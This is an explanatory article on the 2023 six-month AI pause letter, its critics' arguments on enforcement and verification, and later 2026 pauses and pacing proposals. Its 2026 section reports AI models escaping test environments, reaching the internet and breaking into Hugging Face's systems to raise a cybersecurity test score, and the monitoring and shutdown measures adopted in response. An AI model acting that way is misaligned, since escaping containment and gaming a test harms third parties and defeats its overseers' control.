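# Opinion columnists' case against the 2023 six-month AI pause letter

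## What the letter asked for, and which columnists opposed it

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the wider public on 29 March. By then more than a thousand people had signed, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two of the best-known academics in the field, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No company took up the request. Within days, the letter prompted a large number of opinion pieces, many of them hostile. Columnists objected that nobody could enforce a pause, that it would help China, that it came too late, and that it would cost a great deal and be hard to end. Some also suspected signatories of wanting to slow down a rival.

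OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had released GPT-4 two weeks before the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a vast body of text and then writes text of its own. Time's news report on the letter, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (Perrigo, 2023), called it the most powerful AI system anyone had yet released. Ronald Bailey, who firmly opposed the pause, acknowledged in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'* (2023) that it had done better on the bar exam than 90 percent of human test takers. Researchers at Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, reported "sparks" of general intelligence in it, and the letter cites their paper as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks.

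The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014, with Musk among its funders. Its president is Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its stated purpose is to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme, large-scale risks. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* placed the letter close to the outlook of "longtermist" critics of AI, who had warned for more than a decade that a future system might acquire the goal of destroying humanity and the means to do it.

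### The request

The letter asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

A training run is the computation in which a model learns. The model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that encode nothing useful. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips feed it text, compare the word it predicts with the word that actually follows, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the next prediction closer. People use the model only after training, so a halt to training leaves existing products alone. The organisers said in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to ban AI research in general or the systems already on the market.

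The letter does not specify how to measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4." In its FAQ, FLI proposed using training compute, the total amount of computation in a training run, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy for a model's power. Whoever ran the pause could set a compute threshold and stop training runs above it, but FLI did not name a figure. It said the request concerned a very small pool of developers, those able to build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

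The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors." Beyond a general call to track large pools of computing power, they gave no method for verification, which means one party checking that another is keeping to a pause. They also left unclear whether the pause was unilateral, where a company or country stops whatever its rivals do, or conditional, where it promises to stop only when named rivals stop too. The signatories told every lab to stop immediately, which sounds unconditional, but then described a pause that everyone important joins. They didn't say what a single lab should do if the others carried on. If companies could not arrange the pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a legal halt in place of a voluntary one.

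The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, and only on training. It would not have stopped companies from buying chips or building data centres during that time. That could create a compute overhang, in which unused computing power builds up during a pause and lets developers advance suddenly once the pause ends.

The letter called for the labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard of proof in a criminal trial. A footnote cites the AI principles of the OECD, a grouping of mostly rich countries, as legal precedent, but the quoted passage sets a milder standard, that systems not "pose unreasonable safety risk."

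### The measures beyond the pause

Alongside the pause, the signatories wanted developers and policymakers to build up the regulation of AI much faster. They listed seven things as a minimum:

- new and capable regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, which help people to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models
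- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical research on AI safety
- well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

No government could do all this in six months. FLI acknowledged this in the FAQ, where it presented the pause as a way to build political will for measures that would take longer.

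One sentence in the letter goes further than anything on the list, saying that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. The next sentence adds that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects, so a modest system would presumably need less of it. Bailey, who quoted the first sentence but not the second, read the demand as one for nearly perfect foresight. Neither sentence mentions six months. The letter therefore joins a short pause to a standing condition on all powerful AI, and some of the columnists accepted one while rejecting the other.

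The signatories cited human cloning, changes to heritable human genes, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more dangerous) and eugenics as precedents, saying society had already halted each of them. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, and replied that this point had come.

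### The signatures

FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Musk's name led the headlines, but the institute says he and the remaining signatories learned of the text only when they were asked to sign it.

The number of signatories grew quickly. Jeremy Kahn's (2023) Fortune article, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gives the first morning's figure in its headline. By the time of its FAQ, on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. The total had passed 15,000 by early April, according to *The aliens have landed, and we created them*, a Bloomberg column by the historian Niall Ferguson reprinted in BusinessWorld. It had passed 25,000 by 19 April, when the economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) cited that number in *FrankenTech*.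 An FLI PDF made on 5 May 2023 lists 27,565 names. A copy of FLI's page from 23 February 2026 shows 33,705, but a version from later that year shows 31,810. FLI gives no reason there for the drop; it may have deleted doubtful entries.

The PDF also lists prominent signatories, most of them professors. They include the economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims. Three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The list includes no executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta or Anthropic, the people best placed to carry out the request.

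Some names on the list were false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared on it and then disappeared, Perrigo reported, and Time could not confirm that all the signatures were genuine. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also listed but said he had not signed. FLI said that people had broken an embargo by sharing the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it widely, and that some had added names as pranks or with worse motives. By 31 March it had changed its procedure and vouched for everyone at the top of the list, but not for the thousands of names further down, so the totals are approximate. Other organisations confirmed some signatures independently. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, confirmed his in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

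### The hostile columns

Axios reported on 30 March that few people in the technology industry expected a pause, whether voluntary or compulsory. Many criticized the letter anyway. On the same day, Fortune's David Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, sorted their complaints into five groups: the signatories exaggerated what AI could do and had the wrong motives; a pause would do nothing about the harms of existing AI; too much money was at stake for anyone to stop; China would gain; and government intervention would set a bad precedent. Academic researchers, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, made most of the complaints in the first two groups. Newspaper and magazine columnists drew mainly on the other three.

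Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the news company Bloomberg, was the busiest outlet. The technology columnist Parmy Olson responded quickly, and by 1 April a Malaysian newspaper, The Star, had reprinted her column as *Elon Musk wants to pause AI?* (2023). Her headline objected that it was too late to pause, a complaint people usually base on diffusion, the spread of a technology to more makers and users. Two days later, the economist Tyler Cowen followed with *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023). He posted a further extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023).

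The section's editors then published an unsigned editorial, Bloomberg Opinion's *An AI 'Pause' Would Be a Disaster for Innovation* (2023), which the trade site ITPro Today reprinted on 6 April. The text is milder than the headline, and the editors saw little harm in a brief and partial pause if it made people think harder about safety. They objected to the programme behind the pause, and above all to the letter's sentence about confidence. Other opponents of the pause welcomed the editorial, and Technology Liberation Front's *On Pausing AI* (2023), a blog post of 7 April, called it excellent.

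Bailey is the science correspondent of Reason, a libertarian magazine, and his column of 30 March was among the earliest. On 22 June, Reason (2023) compared the letter with a series of failed prophecies of doom. In Britain, The Spectator's *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause* (2023) opened with Albert Einstein's 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to begin work on an atomic bomb before the Nazis had one.

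Two other pieces are harder to class as opposition. Skidelsky, writing for the commentary service Project Syndicate, had little sympathy for the industry and took the danger seriously, but he doubted that the signatories were sincere. A column at UnHerd, a British opinion site, criticized the technology minister, Michelle Donelan, for telling newspaper readers that AI was nothing to fear. The columnist thought that people were right to fear AI but could not avoid it, and wanted the British government to hire people who understood the subject.

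Arguments against the pause also appeared outside the opinion pages, including *Elon Musk wants to pause AI training* in the trade publication TechRadar and *Stop the AI Pause* from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

In the table, a dash marks an author or date that remains unconfirmed.

| Date | Outlet | Author | Stance | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | Reason | Bailey | Against | It demands impossible foresight, and China would not agree |
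| 31 March 2023 | The Spectator | — | Against | The 1939 precedent favours racing a rival |
| By 1 April 2023 | Bloomberg Opinion, reprinted in The Star | Parmy Olson | Sceptical | It is too late |
| 3 April 2023 | Bloomberg Opinion | Cowen | Against | It would politicise AI, harm US security and might never end |
| By 6 April 2023 | Bloomberg Opinion | The editors | Tolerant of a brief pause, against the wider programme | Requiring confidence in advance means stagnation |
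| Early April 2023 | R Street Institute | — | Against | A pause has significant costs and risks of its own |
| 19 April 2023 | Project Syndicate | Skidelsky | Worried about AI, doubtful of the signatories | Some may be jockeying for position |
| 22 June 2023 | Reason | — | Against | Predictions of catastrophe have a poor record |
| — | UnHerd | — | Worried about AI, sees no way to avoid it | Governments need expertise to regulate it |
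| — | TechRadar | Lance Ulanoff | Against | China and Russia would not stop |

### The worried columns

Other columnists thought the signatories were right to be alarmed, and Peggy Noonan thought six months was too short. In *A Six-Month AI Pause?*, published in the Wall Street Journal the week the letter appeared, she wrote that she wanted a pause of a few years and a world congress to make use of that time.

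Her case was mostly about the character of the people in charge of AI, and she said little about how the technology works. She argued that the men who created the internet and the big technology companies were now writing the moral rules for AI by themselves, and that their record was bad. Meta had known that Instagram was toxic for some teenage girls and had kept its research secret. Google had been accused of monopoly, of trying to hide an exposure of user data, and of misleading publishers about its advertising auctions. She also cited other warnings from that week, including an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said it was "not inconceivable" that the technology could wipe out humanity.

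Noonan argues persuasively that the industry should not police itself, but she says much less about who should. She wrote that nobody knew how to regulate AI, or even precisely what to regulate. That is a reason for delay, but not a way to decide when the delay should end. Cowen feared that politicians would extend a six-month pause indefinitely, and Noonan's column is evidence that at least one prominent supporter wanted it to last for years.

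Ferguson shared the fear but had little faith in the remedy. He began with a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to kill everyone on Earth if anyone built it under present conditions, and he wanted a complete, worldwide moratorium. Ferguson tested the idea against the history of nuclear and biological weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have internationalised nuclear research, but the Soviet Union rejected it and an arms race followed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limited the number of nuclear powers, came into force only in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1975, but the Soviets continued their research.

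Ferguson reasoned that if AI is as dangerous as those weapons, a six-month pause will probably achieve little, and a total freeze has about as much chance as the Baruch Plan had. Private ownership of AI makes control harder still. He cited $92 billion of private investment in AI in 2022, more than half of it in the United States, and noted that companies produced 32 significant models that year while universities produced three. He added that AI's defenders all seemed to have a good deal of money in it, while he had none. Ferguson agreed with the signatories about the danger, but his historical comparison is one of the better arguments that their pause would have failed.

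Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, came to support the letter despite its faults. In *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, he discussed Bender's charge of hype, Musk's own ambitions in AI, and the false signatures, which he thought embarrassing for a group that worries about deception by AI. He also took up the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's argument that the business models behind AI matter more than its speed.

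The pace of events won him over. Four months earlier he had thought few AI products lived up to the grander promises. Since then ChatGPT and several rivals had arrived, a fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat had fooled him and many others, and technology companies had been cutting their AI ethics teams. A language model from Meta had leaked onto the internet, and someone soon ran it on a laptop. The leak gave outsiders the model's trained parameters, which developers of open-weight models release deliberately for anyone to download and run, and a pause on new training runs cannot recall copies already released.

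Newton's main evidence for slowing down came from social media, where, he wrote, lies spread faster than anyone can moderate them and slowing viral posts had made the networks more resilient. He gave no measurements, and slowing individual posts is quite different from halting the training of new models. But he thought a pause would do little harm, because everyone would keep the models they already had and governments would get time to catch up, so his argument didn't need a strong analogy. Surprisingly, the Bloomberg editors also thought a brief pause would do little harm, but they feared what it might lead to, whereas Newton feared what would happen without one.

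No Wall Street Journal editorial, column or guest article against the letter between March and June 2023 is documented well enough to name, and Noonan, writing there, wanted more of a pause. Mike Watson mentioned the letter in a sceptical piece for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, but he was arguing against a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He replied that such a body would not save anyone if the alarmists were right about the danger.

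### The organisers' reply

FLI's main answer to its critics is the FAQ it published on 31 March, two days after the letter became widely known. The FAQ came before Cowen's column and the Bloomberg editorial, though FLI called it a live document and said it would keep updating it. Its ten short answers cover the letter's scope and authorship, the charge of hype, present harms, what six months could accomplish, whether other countries would catch up, whether scientists had ever paused before, and the problems with the signatures. FLI notes at the top that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so Bengio or Acemoglu, for example, could defend the pause on quite different grounds.

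None of the ten questions covers how anyone would check compliance or what evidence would be enough to let training resume. Cowen asked the signatories about the evidence three days later. On 12 April FLI added a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*. According to Skidelsky's summary, its proposals included mandatory outside audits, controls on access to computing power and national agencies to regulate AI.

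## The objection that a pause could not be enforced

Critics who called the pause unenforceable usually argued that nobody could define "more powerful than GPT-4" well enough to write a rule, that nobody could check whether a laboratory was obeying, and that the laboratories had no reason to stop and no authority could make them. These are separate problems. A government could define the limit perfectly and still have no way to find a hidden training run, and a company that wanted to stop would need no inspector. Lawmakers have since dealt with much of the definition problem, but there has been little progress since 2023 on checking compliance.

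### What the critics argued

Mallows's *A six month pause on new artificial intelligence won't stop the race* appeared in City AM, a London business newspaper, the week after the letter. He asked why any company would agree to a pause, leaving aside whether one was desirable. Investors, he argued, were backing whoever led the field, and a company that stopped could fall behind for good while its competitors ignored the letter or supported it only in words.

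Mallows thought the signatories' fallback, a government moratorium, was no more promising because it would require governments around the world, including those of the United States and China, to share a purpose and trust one another. He called it "fanciful" to expect even one government to produce suitable rules within six months. The British government had published a white paper the same week as the letter that left AI to existing regulators working within current law.

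John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to a government-imposed moratorium in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, written for the Washington think tank Brookings. He accepted that companies and universities could choose to slow down whenever they liked.

Villasenor argued that no federal or state body had clear legal authority to halt the training of large models. The Federal Trade Commission exists partly to protect competition, but a halt it ordered would push competitors to stop and restart in lockstep. Congress has wider powers, but he thought the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information, might be an obstacle. A company that gathers data lawfully may also have a right to train a model on that data. He called this argument good but untested, and expected someone to challenge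 any moratorium in court immediately.

He also thought evasion would be easy. The government would not raid companies and lacked the staff or equipment to check on them, so it would probably ask companies and universities to certify their own compliance. Even listing who had to certify would be hard. Unless a whistleblower came forward, he wrote, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect."

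Villasenor's legal argument is the weaker one, because he described a gap in American law as it stood in 2023, which legislatures can fill. His point about detection is harder to answer. If nobody can check compliance with an order to pause, the incentives Mallows described stay almost unchanged.

### Why a laboratory would keep going

Mallows was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose sensibly for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in the summer of 2026.

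Suppose two equally strong laboratories, A and B, each decide whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented for illustration. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A continues** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both pause, they gain time for safety work and neither loses ground, so each gets 3. If both continue, they carry the risks of racing, and each gets only 1. If one continues alone, it takes the lead and the customers and gets 5, while the one that paused gets 0.

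If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They both continue and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

Verification changes this because it makes a conditional pause workable. Suppose B promises to stop for as long as A does, and to start again as soon as it catches A cheating. Call the chance of an early catch p. If B catches A, they are racing again and A gets 1. If B misses it, A gets 5. On average, cheating is worth:

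p × 1 + (1 − p) × 5 = 5 − 4p

An honest pause is worth 3 to A, so A gains by cheating only if p, the chance of being caught, is below one half. Cheating is worth 1.4 at p = 0.9, so A should keep its word, but 4.6 at p = 0.1, so A should cheat. Verification lets two laboratories that stop together stay stopped, but it doesn't start a pause, because if B never stops, A still does best by continuing.

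A government order works through penalties instead. Suppose a laboratory that continues must pay a penalty F if caught, again with probability p, so that the expected penalty is pF. If the rival pauses, continuing is now worth 5 − pF, compared with 3 for pausing. If the rival continues, it is worth 1 − pF, compared with 0. Once pF exceeds 2, A should pause whatever B does. A penalty of 4 achieves this if the government catches more than half of offenders, and a penalty of 20 if it catches more than a tenth. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection, but if Villasenor was right and p is close to zero, no realistic penalty is large enough. The order also applies only to laboratories within the government's jurisdiction.

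In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But in the game above, a promise that nobody can check changes none of the payoffs. FLI's better answer was that nobody "wins" by developing a system that may be uncontrollable. If a laboratory believes that, its payoff for continuing alone is much less than 5. If that payoff is 2, A prefers to pause as long as B does too.

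Whether laboratories would keep to a pause depends a lot on how dangerous they think their next model is. Mallows assumed an ordinary commercial race, and in 2023 the companies behaved as if he was right. On 30 May, two months after its letter, the Future of Life Institute (2023) acknowledged that there had been "no hint of a pause" and that competition had intensified.

### Where to draw the line

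Villasenor asked what measure of size a moratorium would use, who would do the measuring, and how to write a limit without loopholes. FLI's answer was training compute, with a threshold that it left blank. The blank is fairly easy to fill. For a large language model, researchers commonly estimate training compute as:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

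OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At about six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI had not released the equivalent figures for GPT-4, but *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute policy paper that followed the letter, includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 took about 7,000 percent more compute than GPT-3. That is 71 times as much, or roughly 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule against training anything "more powerful than GPT-4" could have used that number as its limit.

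By the same estimates, GPT-4 took about eight times as much compute as the next largest model, Google's Minerva. A limit at GPT-4's level would have required OpenAI to stop at once, while its competitors could have made their training runs about eight times larger before reaching it. The terms were therefore unfavorable to OpenAI, the company whose agreement mattered most.

Lawmakers later adopted the same kind of measure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a little under half the estimate for GPT-4. The duties on such models began to apply in August 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later rounds of training as well as the first. These laws are good evidence against the claim that nobody could define the models in question.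 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document, depends on legal compute thresholds.

Neither law prohibits a training run. Both impose duties on developers of models above the threshold, such as assessing risks, publishing a safety framework or reporting serious incidents. In the EU, the developer must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold, which is close to the self-reporting that Villasenor expected. A company has much less reason to hide a large training run from a regulator who wants paperwork than from one who would shut it down. The laws are therefore weak evidence of how well a threshold could be enforced in a moratorium.

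A fixed number also goes out of date. Villasenor foresaw that developers might learn to build powerful AI with smaller systems or less training, and they have. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each token. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, around a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4. A moratorium written in 2023 would therefore have allowed V3, which scored higher than the original GPT-4 on several standard tests.

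The main alternative is to test what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme. If a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once they meet agreed safety standards. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93 percent thought laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has also moved toward this approach, requesting mandatory national rules that are "capability-based" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

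Capability is closer than compute to what worries people, but a limit on it is harder to enforce. A laboratory can calculate the compute for a training run before starting it, but can learn what a model can do only by training it, at least in part, and then testing it well.

### How anyone would check

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* partly fills the gap that the institute's FAQ left on verification. It argues that computing power is easier to monitor than talent, data or algorithms. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies make them.

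FLI wanted governments to monitor the use of computing power in data centres and to grant access to large amounts of it only after a full risk assessment. Companies that sell the hardware or rent it out over the internet would have to check who their customers were. The most ambitious idea was to regulate the chip supply chain so that the chips' built-in software could alert regulators to a large unauthorised training run. FLI cited a detailed design by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard University.

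This answers one of Villasenor's claims quite well. He argued that nuclear moratoriums can feasibly be monitored because uranium and centrifuges are scarce, hard to handle and of little other use, whereas data and computing power are readily available. That is true of ordinary computing power, but much less true of thousands of advanced chips in one place, which are very expensive and use a great deal of electricity. His point about other uses is stronger. A company can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an old one for its customers. An inspector who counts chips from outside can't easily tell which the company is doing, so FLI wanted the alert to come from the chip.

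But nobody could have put such chips into use across the industry during a six-month pause. FLI also admitted that the existing controls had gaps. American licensing rules covered exports to certain countries but not the build-up of equipment inside the United States, and Chinese companies had got round them by renting computing power from cloud providers. The paper is a reasonable plan for monitoring in later years, but it gave OpenAI no way to find out in the spring of 2023 whether Google was observing a pause.

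Supporters of stronger measures often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's leaders proposed a similar body for superintelligence that could inspect systems, restrict how companies used them and require audits. Watson, in his Hudson Institute article, thought this proposal useless against the dangers the alarmists described.

The IAEA's record partly supports Watson's argument. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could report what North Korea was doing but had no power to stop it. But Watson's argument is strongest against people who expect a single uncontrolled system to end the world. For anyone who fears a lesser disaster, an inspectorate that catches most violations could still be worth having.

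Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that inspectors would need enough access to the chip supply chain to know where the biggest data centres were. They would visit those data centres to make sure that no chips were going missing and that nobody was smuggling out a model's parameters. They would also audit the AI systems there against safety and security standards, but no body with these powers exists.

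Researchers at the Internet Governance Project, which studies internet policy, argued that even if governments could reliably detect a breach, they would have no way to enforce a pause on a large and powerful country. They added that a pause that did work would involve surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The enforcement problem applies mainly between countries. Within one country, a government can fine a company or close its data centre, so the chance of detection matters much more.

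### Who could give the order

Some campaigners for a halt soon gave up on voluntary action. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called voluntary commitments by AI companies inappropriate and insufficient. They proposed a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train any one system, but no government has adopted a cap.

The American government has nevertheless turned out to have more power over AI companies than Villasenor expected. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary review of the most capable models, giving the government up to 30 days with each one before the developer released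 it to other partners.

All of this concerned finished models. The government restricted who could use them, which is fairly easy to observe, but did not order anyone to stop training. Villasenor's claim that a moratorium on training has no clear legal basis remains untested.

### Companies that stopped by themselves

In August 2026 OpenAI did part of what the signatories asked for in 2023. The month before, its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Separately, OpenAI found early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

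OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold while it did smaller ones to see how the models behaved. It had also tightened its monitoring, which it estimated took an extra 20 percent or so of the computing power being monitored.

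On 20 September OpenAI began a wider halt, stopping training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after another model got out of its test environment and onto the internet. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) summarised a report on the halt in The Verge. The halt ended on 1 October. In November OpenAI published new safeguards. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the company now trains its models without an internet connection and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

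In mid-August, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, still maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around the start of September, it disclosed that it had also paused, halting training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

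These pauses disprove the strongest version of the incentive argument, that no leading company would ever stop while its competitors carried on. Both companies stopped while preparing to sell shares to the public. Their reasons fit the game above, because the models had become a danger to the companies' own security and reputation, so they had less to gain from continuing.

These pauses are much weaker evidence that the pause proposed in 2023 could have worked. OpenAI stopped for two weeks and then for eleven days, while the signatories wanted at least six months. Each company also chose what to stop and when to start again. Most importantly, neither had to prove to a competitor that it had stopped. OpenAI can halt a model in its own data centres in seconds, but Google can't see inside them to check. Outsiders learned of the August pauses from the companies' announcements, and Anthropic's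 came weeks after the event. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

### Competitors stopping together

Anthropic had proposed a joint arrangement on 4 June 2026, before any of these pauses, in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's central promise. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if there were systems to verify what other companies were doing and if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

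This is a conditional pause, the option that the 2023 signatories had left unclear. Anthropic said that a pause by one company would do little more than change who was in front. A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would settle disputes.

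Anthropic's proposal is better designed than the 2023 letter's, but it is a much weaker commitment because the company promised nothing until somebody built a system that doesn't exist. Anthropic had also given up a stronger promise a few months earlier. According to the commentary site Live in the Future, its 2023 safety policy required it to stop development if its models got ahead of its safety measures, and in February 2026 it replaced that requirement with non-binding goals. The Internet Governance Project objected that Anthropic was offering research on verification when the hard part was getting rivals, especially rival states, to commit to any institution.

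On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

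They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The letter largely concedes the columnists' point about enforcement. Its signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. Mallows and Villasenor had said much the same from outside the industry three years earlier. The signatories were the people who would have to comply with a pause, and some of them had the authority to stop a training run immediately.

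The signatories were still a minority of their colleagues. Soon after the letter was published, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, on thezvi, put them at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter.

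Critics attacked the signatories from opposite sides. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of them, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quoted him along with the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the signatories were playing down the danger. He welcomed their admission that society might need to buy time but found the wording too hedged, and he doubted that security measures and oversight could contain a self-improving system.

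Sinofsky was right that they could stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic soon showed. But a company loses little by stopping alone for two weeks to repair its security, while stopping alone for six months, the length of pause the signatories requested, may leave it with the 0 in the table. A fairer criticism is that the companies could have started building the tools themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and one of the signatories, said he would like laboratories to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

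American competition law could prevent AI companies from agreeing to a joint pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its purpose. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look exactly like such a deal. A company that pauses on its own is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. But the commitments, inspections and penalties that would enforce a joint pause would also be evidence of an agreement.

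The companies also could not count on safety as a defence. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Most of the problem would disappear if Congress required the pause, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

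*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Felstead wants only a narrow exemption, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion.

Some lawmakers thought the companies should not wait for Congress. On 3 September the sponsors of the AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked the laboratories to set up a pacing framework immediately. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wanted the companies to negotiate the framework jointly and outsiders to verify it. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They asked for a voluntary agreement because their own laws, which they called the three strongest state laws in the country, did not provide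 for a pause.

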